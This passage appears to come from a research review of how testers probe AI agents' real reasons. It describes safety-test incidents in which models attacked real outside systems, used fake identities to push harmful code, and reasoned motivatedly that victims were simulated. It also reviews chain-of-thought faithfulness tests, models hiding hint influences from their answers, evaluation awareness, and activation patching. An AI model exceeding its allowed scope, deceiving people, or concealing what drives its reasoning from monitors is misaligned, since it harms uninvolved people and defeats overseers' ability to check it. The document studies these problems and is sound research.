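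When the model answered follow-up questions, the descriptions gave a stable signal of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 cases (4%). Anthropic notes that a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text the model was writing, and it calls the activation results inconclusive on their own. Reading an activation also doesn't change what the model computes, so even an accurate reading would show only that the model represented the information, not that the information influenced its action.

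### Two models with different reasons

The same study covers an unreleased research model that attacked outside systems after its practice target went offline. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company, which could suggest that it wanted to avoid harming real targets. But when Anthropic resampled from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Replacing the company's name with a fictitious one reduced this to 0%. Adding a statement to the model's reasoning that the situation was real raised it to 100%, and adding one that it was simulated reduced it to 0%. A neutral insertion gave 14%, so interrupting the reasoning accounts for little of the rise to 100%.

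This model's belief that its targets were simulated looks like an operative reason, since strengthening or weakening it changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction. Ordinary evidence rarely weakened the belief enough to make the model stop. The 5.5% figure has two possible interpretations. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about an even chance of stopping within 12 stretches (1 − 0.945¹² = 0.49). If whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

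When the research model was explicitly told it could end the task if the environment had failed, it did so every time within four turns of discovering that its target was offline. This suggests that the model attacked partly because it had no acceptable way to quit.

Claude Opus 4.7 went wrong for another reason. It attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, and in its reasoning it openly described the site as real. When the researchers asked, it said that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorisation 75% of the time. It usually supposed that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers. This explanation makes different predictions about two kinds of edit, and the researchers tried both:

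| Edit to the Opus 4.7 transcript | Any contact with the real system | Contact beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 20.8% |
| Record showing a long-established business | 67% | 16.7% |
| Notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% | 2.1% |
| Operator's message prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The business record serves as a matched control. It also adds text about the company, but it bears on whether the target is real, which the model already accepted, and it made almost no difference. Evidence about permission made a large difference. Presumed permission is the best supported of the reasons in these incidents, but the notice and the message were also prohibitions, so a model that obeyed any prohibition without ever thinking about permission would have behaved the same way. Evidence that the organisers had no arrangement with the company, with no prohibition attached,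 would help to distinguish these two explanations. Opus 4.7 questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of re-runs, which gives some reason to suspect that it was simply obeying prohibitions.

### Sixteen edits and an attack that continued

A separate incident occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. During a cybersecurity test in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into the software project of a real person who had no connection with the test, and used fake accounts to press for the code's approval. The code was never accepted, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI's researchers were still unsure when the agent had understood that its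 actions were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by editing the compaction summary the model would read before resuming its task. They added up to 16 pieces of information stating or implying that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the results of its commands, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

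After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet it carried on with the attack in every continuation that Järviniemi and colleagues observed, even with all 16 edits. When they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 continuations (12%). They emphasise those three, but the fall from every continuation to 12% is at least as informative. Facts that made the harm obvious changed the model's answers but not its behaviour, whereas a prohibition changed its behaviour in most cases, much as it did for Opus 4.7.

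In the same experiment, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three more from Anthropic (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. Opus 5.5, the seventh model, did not attack. The gap between answers and behaviour depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

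They also examined the models' arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 types of justification that they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 found a file in the project meant for AI coding assistants and inferred that the maintainer was itself an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than any other model tested, including less capable ones. All the errors favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mistakes caused by carelessness alone should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion, so Järviniemi and colleagues describe the pattern as motivated reasoning, probably to finish the task.

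Anthropic's own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day in October, reports that Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), which covers both analyses, reports that recognising the harm early made an attack less likely, but once an attack had begun, it almost never stopped.

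### Momentum and unrealistic edits

That last finding suggests that a model may continue an attack mainly because it is already attacking. Anthropic tested this with Mythos 5 by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in bounds. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. The reminder may also have had less effect simply because other text followed it. A control with three turns of unrelated text would show how much of the decline comes from the model's own actions.

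Momentum may help explain why the two studies of Mythos 5 seem to conflict. Anthropic put its flat statement that the target was real in the latest command result, just before the decision, and this stopped the original plan. AISI put its edits in a summary that also described the attack in progress, and the model then had up to 50 turns to drift back to the attack.

Earlier actions can't be the whole explanation, because other models behaved differently after the same actions. Anthropic had nine models continue from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan. On the next turn, Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85%, and Opus 5 100%. However, a transcript may influence a model less if another model wrote it, and Opus 5 almost always proceeded when continuing the research model's transcript.

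Some of the edits may also have been hard to believe. A summary that still treats the maintainer as part of the exercise contradicts itself once 16 corrections are added, and in its reasoning Mythos 5 remarked on contradictions. A model might reasonably distrust such a summary or keep to the older plan. But the same summaries led Mythos 5 to answer, when asked, that the attack would do harm, so it had not simply dismissed the new information.

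The direct questions are also flawed, because the answers come from separate continuations in which somebody has just drawn the model's attention to the issue. In many of the attacks, the model never raised it. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the continuations that ended in an attack included explicit reasoning about harm to real people. In some attacks, therefore, the model may not have considered the harm, rather than having decided to accept it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model to give good answers about harm without teaching it to act on them during long, difficult tasks.

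Together, the edits give little support to the claim that Mythos 5 attacked because it was confident its targets were simulated. It attacked about as often when it was openly unsure, and it kept attacking when it would have said, if asked, that the victim was real. Its drive to finish the task explains more of the results. Uncertainty about the target served as an excuse that a sufficiently clear and recent statement could remove.

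### When the agent suspects a test

All of these follow-up experiments took place in a simulation, and an agent that notices this may behave differently. It may attack because it decides that the systems around it are fake and nobody will be hurt, in which case the test will overstate the danger. It may also behave well because it decides that somebody is testing its conduct, and the test will then understate the danger. Suspicion is therefore a confounder, since an edit meant to make a victim look more real may also make the scene look more like a test of conduct, and either could cause the change in behaviour.

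Google DeepMind had the same problem in the shutdown experiments. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance warning, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle it was supposed to solve. It did so in 89% of the non-compliant runs with a warning, though there were fewer of these.

Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their edited-summary experiment because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. They included it in a larger evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, which measured how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to somebody outside the exercise. The rate was 60% for Mythos 5, 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated.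 Its attacks still broke its instructions, but they are weak evidence of what it would do to a real person.

Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs, so that suspicion explains little about its attacks. It matters more for the apparent improvement in Anthropic's later models, which attacked far less but also suspected a test of their conduct much more often. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models were being careful because they recognised a test. Anthropic's September study offers some support for the training explanation, since adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate evaluation. In its own simulated version of the exercise, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus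 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated.

The problem persists in later releases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the published safety assessment of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, an investigation of the model's internals linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Measuring this effect requires changing the model's suspicion that it is being tested without changing its situation. Researchers have tried to do this by steering the model's activations.

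## Editing the reasoning a model writes down

The edits to Mythos 5's situation tested its written reasoning indirectly, but researchers can also test such reasoning more directly. A chain of thought is the text a language model writes before it answers or acts, and a reasoning model is trained to write a long one. Many researchers read this text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

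A model might work out its answer from the steps it writes, or settle on an answer first and then write steps that lead to it. The text can look the same in both cases, so testers edit the question or the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to a blog post titled *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature affected the models' answers, but none of the chains of thought mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used a common version of the test:

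1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer, say A.
2. Choose another option at random, say C, and add a sentence to the question stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Ask the question again, and keep only the cases where the answer switches to C.
4. Check whether the new chain of thought mentions the professor's opinion.

Some answers would switch to C whatever the added sentence said. Suppose that on 100 four-option questions, the answer switches to the hinted option 30 times and to each of the other two options 4 times. About 4 of the 30 switches probably had nothing to do with the professor's hint, so a chain of thought that didn't mention it in those cases would not have left out a reason for the switch.

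Zaman and Srivastava ran the test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In every combination of model, task and hint, when the model switched its answer, its chain of thought did not mention the hint at least 80% of the time. The figure was close to 100% when the hint was in a metadata tag, or when black squares marked the right option in the worked examples and the suggested option in the question. The researchers used another language model to label whether each chain of thought mentioned the hint, and its labels matched theirs 80% of the time.

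Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in 2025 and found that they too leave out hints that influenced them. These models produce a long stretch of thinking and a shorter answer for the user, and the result depends heavily on which of the two texts the tester reads. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases where 12 open-weight reasoning models followed a misleading hint. The answer didn't acknowledge the hint in more than half of these cases, and neither text did in 11.8%. Both texts acknowledged the hint in 58.8% of cases where it was a professor's opinion, while only the thinking did in 62.7% of cases where it was of a type Young classes as unethical.

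*Lie to Me* (2026) reports an extreme example in which GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its thinking texts and 0.0% of its answers. The figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search, but the model would look almost entirely faithful to a tester who read only its thinking texts and entirely unfaithful to one who read only its answers.

*Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* also counts missing mentions of the hint when the model kept its original answer, which it did in 67–76% of the paper's cases. A missing mention is much weaker evidence of unfaithfulness in these cases, because the hint may have had no influence to report.

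### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

The hint test changes the question and lets the model write its own reasoning. Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning instead in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the four kinds of edit Lanham and colleagues used. In a made-up example, a model multiplies 17 by 24 by writing that 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and the total is 408.

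- Early answering cuts the text off, perhaps after 340, and makes the model answer immediately.
- Adding mistakes changes 340 to 350 and lets the model continue from there.
- Filler tokens replace the whole text with dots.
- Paraphrasing rewords the steps but keeps their meaning.

If the answer stays the same after one of the first three edits, that counts as a sign of unfaithfulness, because the model apparently didn't need the text. Paraphrasing is judged the opposite way, because a changed answer suggests that the model depended on something in the wording other than its meaning.

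If the model reads 350 and answers 418, it has used the edited step. If it still answers 408, it may have ignored the text, or noticed the mistake and redone the sum. It may also have used the text in the original run and reached the answer another way once the text was wrong, much as the retrained hospital model switched to the doctor's summary. An unchanged answer shows that the model didn't need the original text, but not that it made no use of it.

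In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) contradicted the first reasoning step of an agent built on GPT-4o and let it continue. The final answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases and 96% of science cases, but in only 20% of mathematical ones. These rates are rough, since the paper describes 500 questions but discusses results from only 30 reasoning traces. Khanzadeh calls the unchanged cases "reasoning theater", but also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its usual answer. An agent that corrects a false statement about global warming has read the statement and rejected it, so its unchanged answer is poor evidence that it ignores what it writes.

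A changed answer can also wrongly suggest that the model relied on its written reasoning. Few models are trained on text with a row of dots in place of the reasoning, so this edit may disrupt the answer only because the input is unlike the training data.

### Testing the tests

To find out which of these tests work, researchers need explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava created such explanations by editing the facts a model has learned. They edited one version of a model to give Berlin as the capital of France and another to give London. Both versions should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

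They then gave both explanations to the same version of the model and applied a test to each. Suppose that replacing the Berlin explanation with dots lowers the Berlin model's confidence in its answer by 30 percentage points, and replacing the London explanation lowers it by 5. The test has correctly given the higher score to the faithful explanation. A test's overall score is

*D* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *d*ᵢ

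where *N* is the number of pairs, and *d*ᵢ is 1 if the faithful explanation scores higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it scores lower. Random scoring would give 0.5. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and then Gemma 2 (9 billion).

| Edit to the reasoning | Fact checking | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
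| Early answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |

The filler tokens test did best and was the only one that reliably beat chance. Adding mistakes and paraphrasing were close to chance, and early answering did no better on multi-step questions, where people would most like to check a model's reasoning. The table leaves out a fourth task, on analogies, because the edits to the models' beliefs often failed there.

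These scores use the size of the drop in confidence. Lanham and colleagues' original tests recorded only whether the answer changed, and the filler-token test in that form scored between 0.44 and 0.50 for Qwen on the same three tasks. Ties probably explain much of this result, since a yes-or-no test can't separate two explanations if neither edit changes the answer. Testers with access to the model's probabilities should use them.

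The method has its own limits. Zaman and Srivastava mostly edited beliefs by putting the new fact in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves instead of taking them from the models. The method also can't assess tests in which the model writes a new explanation after each edit, such as the hint test and the word-insertion test.

### Changing a word in the question

The word-insertion test works on any explanation, whether the model writes it before or after its answer. Atanasova and colleagues proposed the original version, the counterfactual test, in 2023. The tester inserts a word into the question and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, a faithful explanation should mention the inserted word. Let *I* be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 if it didn't, and let *M* be 1 if the new explanation mentions the word and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

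CT = *P*(*M* = 1 | *I* = 1)

A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation, which reveals nothing about the words that influenced it. The correlational counterfactual test, or CCT, fixes this by also counting mentions of words that made little difference:

CCT = corr(*M*, *D*), where *D* = ½ Σₖ |*p*ₖ − *p*′ₖ|

Here *p*ₖ and *p*′ₖ are the probabilities the model gives to answer *k* before and after the insertion, and corr is the ordinary correlation coefficient. If the probabilities of three answers go from 70%, 20% and 10% to 50%, 40% and 10%, *D* is 0.2. The score is high only if the explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones.

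Some companies don't release their models' probabilities, so Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, proposed a simpler version that needs only the answers:

phi-CCT = corr(*M*, *I*)

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 insertions, of which 100 change the answer. Two invented models would score as follows.

| | Mentions when the answer changed | Mentions when it did not | CT | phi-CCT |
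|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective model | 60 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 60% | 0.28 |
| Wordy model | 90 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 90% | 0 |

The original test scores the wordy model higher, even though that model's explanations mention 90% of the inserted words whether or not they mattered. The phi version gives that model a score of zero. Across Siegel and colleagues' experiments, the phi version accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT scores, while the original test accounted for 6%.

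Siegel and colleagues tested 62 models with between 500 million and 72 billion parameters. Half were pretrained models, which continue text, and half were the same models after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests. The models had to judge how two sentences relate, answer commonsense questions and spot the sentence that defies common sense. The researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs, kept the 5% that sounded most natural, and evaluated 20,000 insertions for each task.

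Larger models generally scored higher, but instruction tuning had no consistent effect. Tuned models did better on the commonsense questions and pretrained models on the sentence pairs, and differences in explanation length seem to account for much of this. A longer explanation mentions more of the words that mattered, but also more of those that didn't. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), which measures faithfulness by patching activations, found that models with alignment training tended to give more faithful explanations, so the conclusion about this kind of training depends on the measure.

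The result on size has another possible interpretation. A larger model may know better which words would sway any competent reader, and mention those without using any knowledge of its own processing. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their own choices in a similar way. A useful control would be to have one model explain another's answers. If the scores stayed as high, the explanations would reflect general knowledge about the task rather than knowledge of the model being explained.

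### Patching the activations behind the text

When a tester rewrites a step, the model reads the new words and may simply follow them. Researchers have therefore begun to keep the words fixed and change the model's activations instead. They use activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, designed a task in which they could predict the answer each edit should produce. The model reads a list of facts about invented words, each stating that some relation of X is Y, and follows a chain of two to six of them to an answer. It has to write down the result of every step. The test then runs as follows:

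1. Change one fact in the list, so that a particular step gives a different result. The list already contains the facts needed to continue from there, so the new final answer is known in advance.
2. Run the model on the changed list, and save its activations at the point where it writes the new result.
3. Run it on the original list, and insert the saved activations where it writes the original result. The visible text stays the same.
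4. Let the model continue, and check whether it gives the predicted new answer.

A patch that merely damaged the computation would rarely produce the exact answer predicted. In the model Qwen3-4B, patching layer 8 of 36 produced it 76.9% of the time. Inserting the same activations at random positions produced it 11.3% of the time, and patching after the model had answered never did. Patching the fact in the original list, which Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treated as the upper limit, produced it 83% of the time. The written steps therefore carried most of the information the model used.

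They also rewrote the same steps in the visible text, which produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. In a matched comparison, 111 cases responded only to the text edit and 14 only to the patch. The difference was largest on the easiest problems, at 20.2 percentage points for two-step chains compared with 6.6 for six-step chains. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness and that testers should treat its results as an upper limit.

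That may be right, but the two edits also differ in strength. Rewriting a word changes the activations at every layer, while a patch at layer 8 leaves the original word's activations in earlier layers unchanged, and these can still affect later steps. Some of the gap may therefore come from patches that only partly replaced the step, and patching would then understate faithfulness.

A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, depended less on its written steps. Patches produced the predicted answer 54.8% of the time overall, falling from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step ones. The larger model's rate stayed between 75% and 79% regardless of the number of steps. These figures cover only the problems each model solved in the required format, 224 of 250 for the larger model and 120 for the smaller.

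Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, measured damage instead of aiming for a known answer. They ran a model with and without a chain of thought, then inserted activations from the run without it at the positions of the reasoning text. Let Δ_R be the resulting fall in the log-probability of the reference answer, and Δ_C the fall after a matched control that patches the same number of positions outside the reasoning. Their mediation index for a layer is

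CMI = max(0, Δ_R − Δ_C) / (Δ_R + Δ_C)

If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and the control lowers it by 0.2, the index is 0.5. The index is set to zero when both drops are tiny, because the ratio would then be mostly noise.

On a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, the average index over all layers was low for every model, with a maximum of 0.123. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which was trained specially for reasoning, scored 0.082, while Phi-4, nearly four times its size, scored 0.0065. Qwen3-4B scored 0.0000. Two unrelated models have identical results in every column, which looks like a copying error, so some of the numbers need checking.

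Qwen3-4B scored zero here but 76.9% in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's study, most likely because the tasks differ. A model can't know facts about invented words in advance, so it has to work out each link in the chain, and writing the links down helps. It may already know whether Aristotle could have used a laptop, in which case it has little use for its written steps. In line with this, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues found higher scores on arithmetic problems that needed more calculation. They caution that a low index doesn't prove the model bypassed its text. If the model reads the reasoning in its early layers and copies the information to other positions, patching the reasoning in later layers will have no effect.

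Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, traced an influence that models usually leave out of their written reasoning. They gave two models accounts of real moral disputes and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. In half of the runs, the user added that they thought the writer was in the wrong but were curious about the model's view. This lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma 4 and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a DeepSeek model. A keyword search of 500 responses from each model found that Gemma acknowledged the suggestion in 4 and DeepSeek in 113. The suggestion may not have changed anything in many of the responses, so these counts don't measure how often the reasoning was unfaithful.

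To find where the influence travelled, Im and colleagues fixed a response and compared the model's next-word probabilities with and without the suggestion in the prompt. They trained a small add-on network to reproduce the difference by editing the model's activations, and looked at where its edits mattered most. Many of the important positions were in the final question or at spaces, line breaks and punctuation marks. Patching the important positions in the original model removed 16.2% of the difference in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek, consistently more than patching the same number of random positions. Some patches changed the model's wording, for instance making it more likely to write that an apology left the author feeling "guilt" instead of "suspicious".

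Part of a user's influence passes through blank space and punctuation, so rewording the reasoning would not affect that part. More than 80% of the influence is still unexplained.

### Incomplete, misleading or still informative

Researchers disagree about how much failures on hint tests matter. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that the tests don't distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. A chain of thought condenses a large parallel computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out, but the steps it includes may still be part of the model's real reasoning.

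They offer three kinds of evidence. The first is that many of the texts that failed the hint test passed other tests. In the filler-token test, replacing the text with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of these cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. A second test makes the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time. For one of the models, it found at least one step that mattered in at least half of the cases it could assess. Both results are weaker than they look. They used the yes-or-no form of the filler-token test, which did no better than chance for Qwen in their other study. The unlearning test counts a text as faithful if any single step passes, so a longer text has more chances to pass.

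Their second argument is that a model will often mention the hint if it gets more attempts. If *n* sampled responses follow the hint and *c* of them mention it, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen responses mentions it is

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With the professor hint, this reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma 3 at *k* = 16, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. With the other two types of hint, it barely rose. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign of incompleteness. But the measure goes up with *k* whenever the model mentions the hint occasionally. If 4 of 32 responses mention it, faithful@1 is 0.125 and faithful@16 is 0.95, although seven out of eight readers would still see a response that left it out.

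The third argument is more persuasive. Zaman and Srivastava used mediation analysis, which separates the part of the hint's effect that passes through the written reasoning from the part that bypasses it. They found that reasoning that never mentioned the hint could still carry some of its influence. The model was therefore using the written reasoning to reach its answer, rather than just adding it after deciding.

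That doesn't make the text a faithful account of why the model chose C. If the text gives only reasons based on C's merits, a reader will conclude that those reasons were enough, yet the same model chose A when it wasn't given the professor's opinion. The opinion may have shaped the argument, and the argument may have produced the answer, but the reader still gets a false idea of what would change the model's answer. Leaving out the opinion matters less if the reader only wants to know whether the model relied on the steps it wrote.

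*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines whether an overseer can detect what a model is doing from its reasoning, even when the reasoning is inaccurate. METR gave three models maths problems that the models had failed in all of 10 attempts, along with a clue to the answer, so a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles that the models couldn't solve without writing out their reasoning.

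METR distinguished strict faithfulness, which requires the text to acknowledge the clue, from a relaxed version that also accepts a text showing every major step. Suppose the clue is that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2, and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The text fails the strict test because it gives a false source for the calculation, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows the steps. Models often failed the strict test, even with complex clues. But in 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed test.

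It also had OpenAI's o3 judge whether the model had used a clue, given the problem, the reasoning and the answer but not the clue itself. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It detected about 99% even when the clue was so simple that the model didn't need to reason about it.

These results come from favourable conditions. The models often ignored the clues, so METR used what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make them use the clues reliably, which may also have made them mention the clues more. The problems were also very hard, so a correct answer stood out if no real solution led up to it, an advantage that an overseer might lack. If clue use were as rare as 1 run in 1,000, the detector would flag about 38 runs that used no clue for each one that did.

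METR's evidence and the hint tests mostly concern different kinds of influence. A model that needs several steps to decode a clue has to do much of the work in writing, where an overseer can read it and an edit can disrupt it. A user's opinion needs no decoding, so it can influence a moral judgement without any written working. In METR's maths problems, missing working could itself reveal that the model had used the clue, but a model can write an ordinary argument for either side of a moral dispute. Reading the reasoning is therefore more likely to reveal a complicated plan than a simple bias.

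## Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. It can test any part of the network's computation, not just the positions where the model writes its reasoning. Researchers mostly use it to find which components produce a behaviour. Closely related edits that change what a network represents, such as the colour of a piece on a game board or the route an agent plans to take, come nearer to testing an agent's reasons.

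### Three runs and a score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure for a model that knows where landmarks are:

1. In the clean run, give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save its activations.
2. In the contrasting run, usually called the corrupted run, give it "The Colosseum is in" and record the output, "Rome".
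3. In the patched run, give it the Colosseum sentence again, but overwrite one component's activations with those saved from the clean run. Later layers compute as usual from the altered numbers.
4. Compare the output with the other two runs, then repeat for other components.

A language model gives every possible next word a score called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Testers often measure the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and put this difference on a common scale:

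effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.75, meaning the patch closed three-quarters of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean output scores 1.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to probability as a measure of a patch's effect, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can also rise when a patch merely damages the computation. If the damage left "Paris" and "Rome" with equal logits, the difference would rise from −1 to 0 and the effect would be 0.25, although nothing had pointed the model towards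 Paris. The tester can detect this by looking at the two logits separately. As a matched control, the tester could also copy the same activations from a sentence about another landmark in Rome, which should not change the answer.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results, and illustrate this with a component C that depends on components A and B.

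If C needs both A and B, restoring A alone does not restore C, because B still has its corrupted value. Breaking either one stops the behaviour, so only the necessity test detects their roles. If either A or B is enough for C, as with the robot that goes north whenever that corridor is shorter or brighter, only the sufficiency test detects them.

"Sufficient" also has a limited meaning here. In another invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to produce the answer. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize" because its saved activation already contains the result of the earlier step. A tester who stopped there would miss the component that did the copying.

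### The contrasting input sets the question

Patching can detect only information that differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the choice of contrast changes what a tester finds out about the sentence "The Colosseum is in":

| Contrast | What patching locates |
|---|---|
| The same words in Italian | Where the model represents the language |
| "The Louvre is in" | Where it represents the landmark and recalls its location |
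| "in the city of" against "in the country of" | Where it represents which fact to recall |

Swapping a component's activations between two runs may have no effect even if the component is essential, because it may do the same thing in both runs. For example, if two runs use the same sentence about which country a person leads, but one names Angela Merkel and the other Joe Biden, swapping activations won't reveal the components that make the answer a country. A test of whether a purchasing agent chose a vendor for its price should compare two runs that differ only in the prices.

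Some researchers have created the contrast by adding random noise to the model's representation of the key words. Zhang and Nanda tested a larger version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to compare this method with replacing the words. The effect of patching one type of layer peaked clearly around layer 16 when they added noise, but the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out when they replaced the words. They suspect that noise puts the model in internal states it wouldn't normally reach, and they recommend replacing the words.

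### A circuit for choosing a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the standard early case, explains how the smallest GPT-2 model finishes sentences that name two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model gave the right name, here "Mary", a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two.

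Wang and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible. An attention head is a small unit that copies information from some words to the position of another, and this model has 144 of them. They worked backwards from the output using path patching, which changes a component's influence along one chosen route and leaves its other routes alone. They found 26 heads that together carry out three steps:

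1. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Others stop the later heads from attending to the repeated name.
3. Three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

Such a set of components is called a circuit. To test their circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference. They called this faithfulness, but it measures only how well the circuit performs, and a circuit can perform well while leaving out parts the model uses.

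They therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still performed alike. The two did when the removed heads were random sets or whole classes. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference, so the explanation was incomplete.

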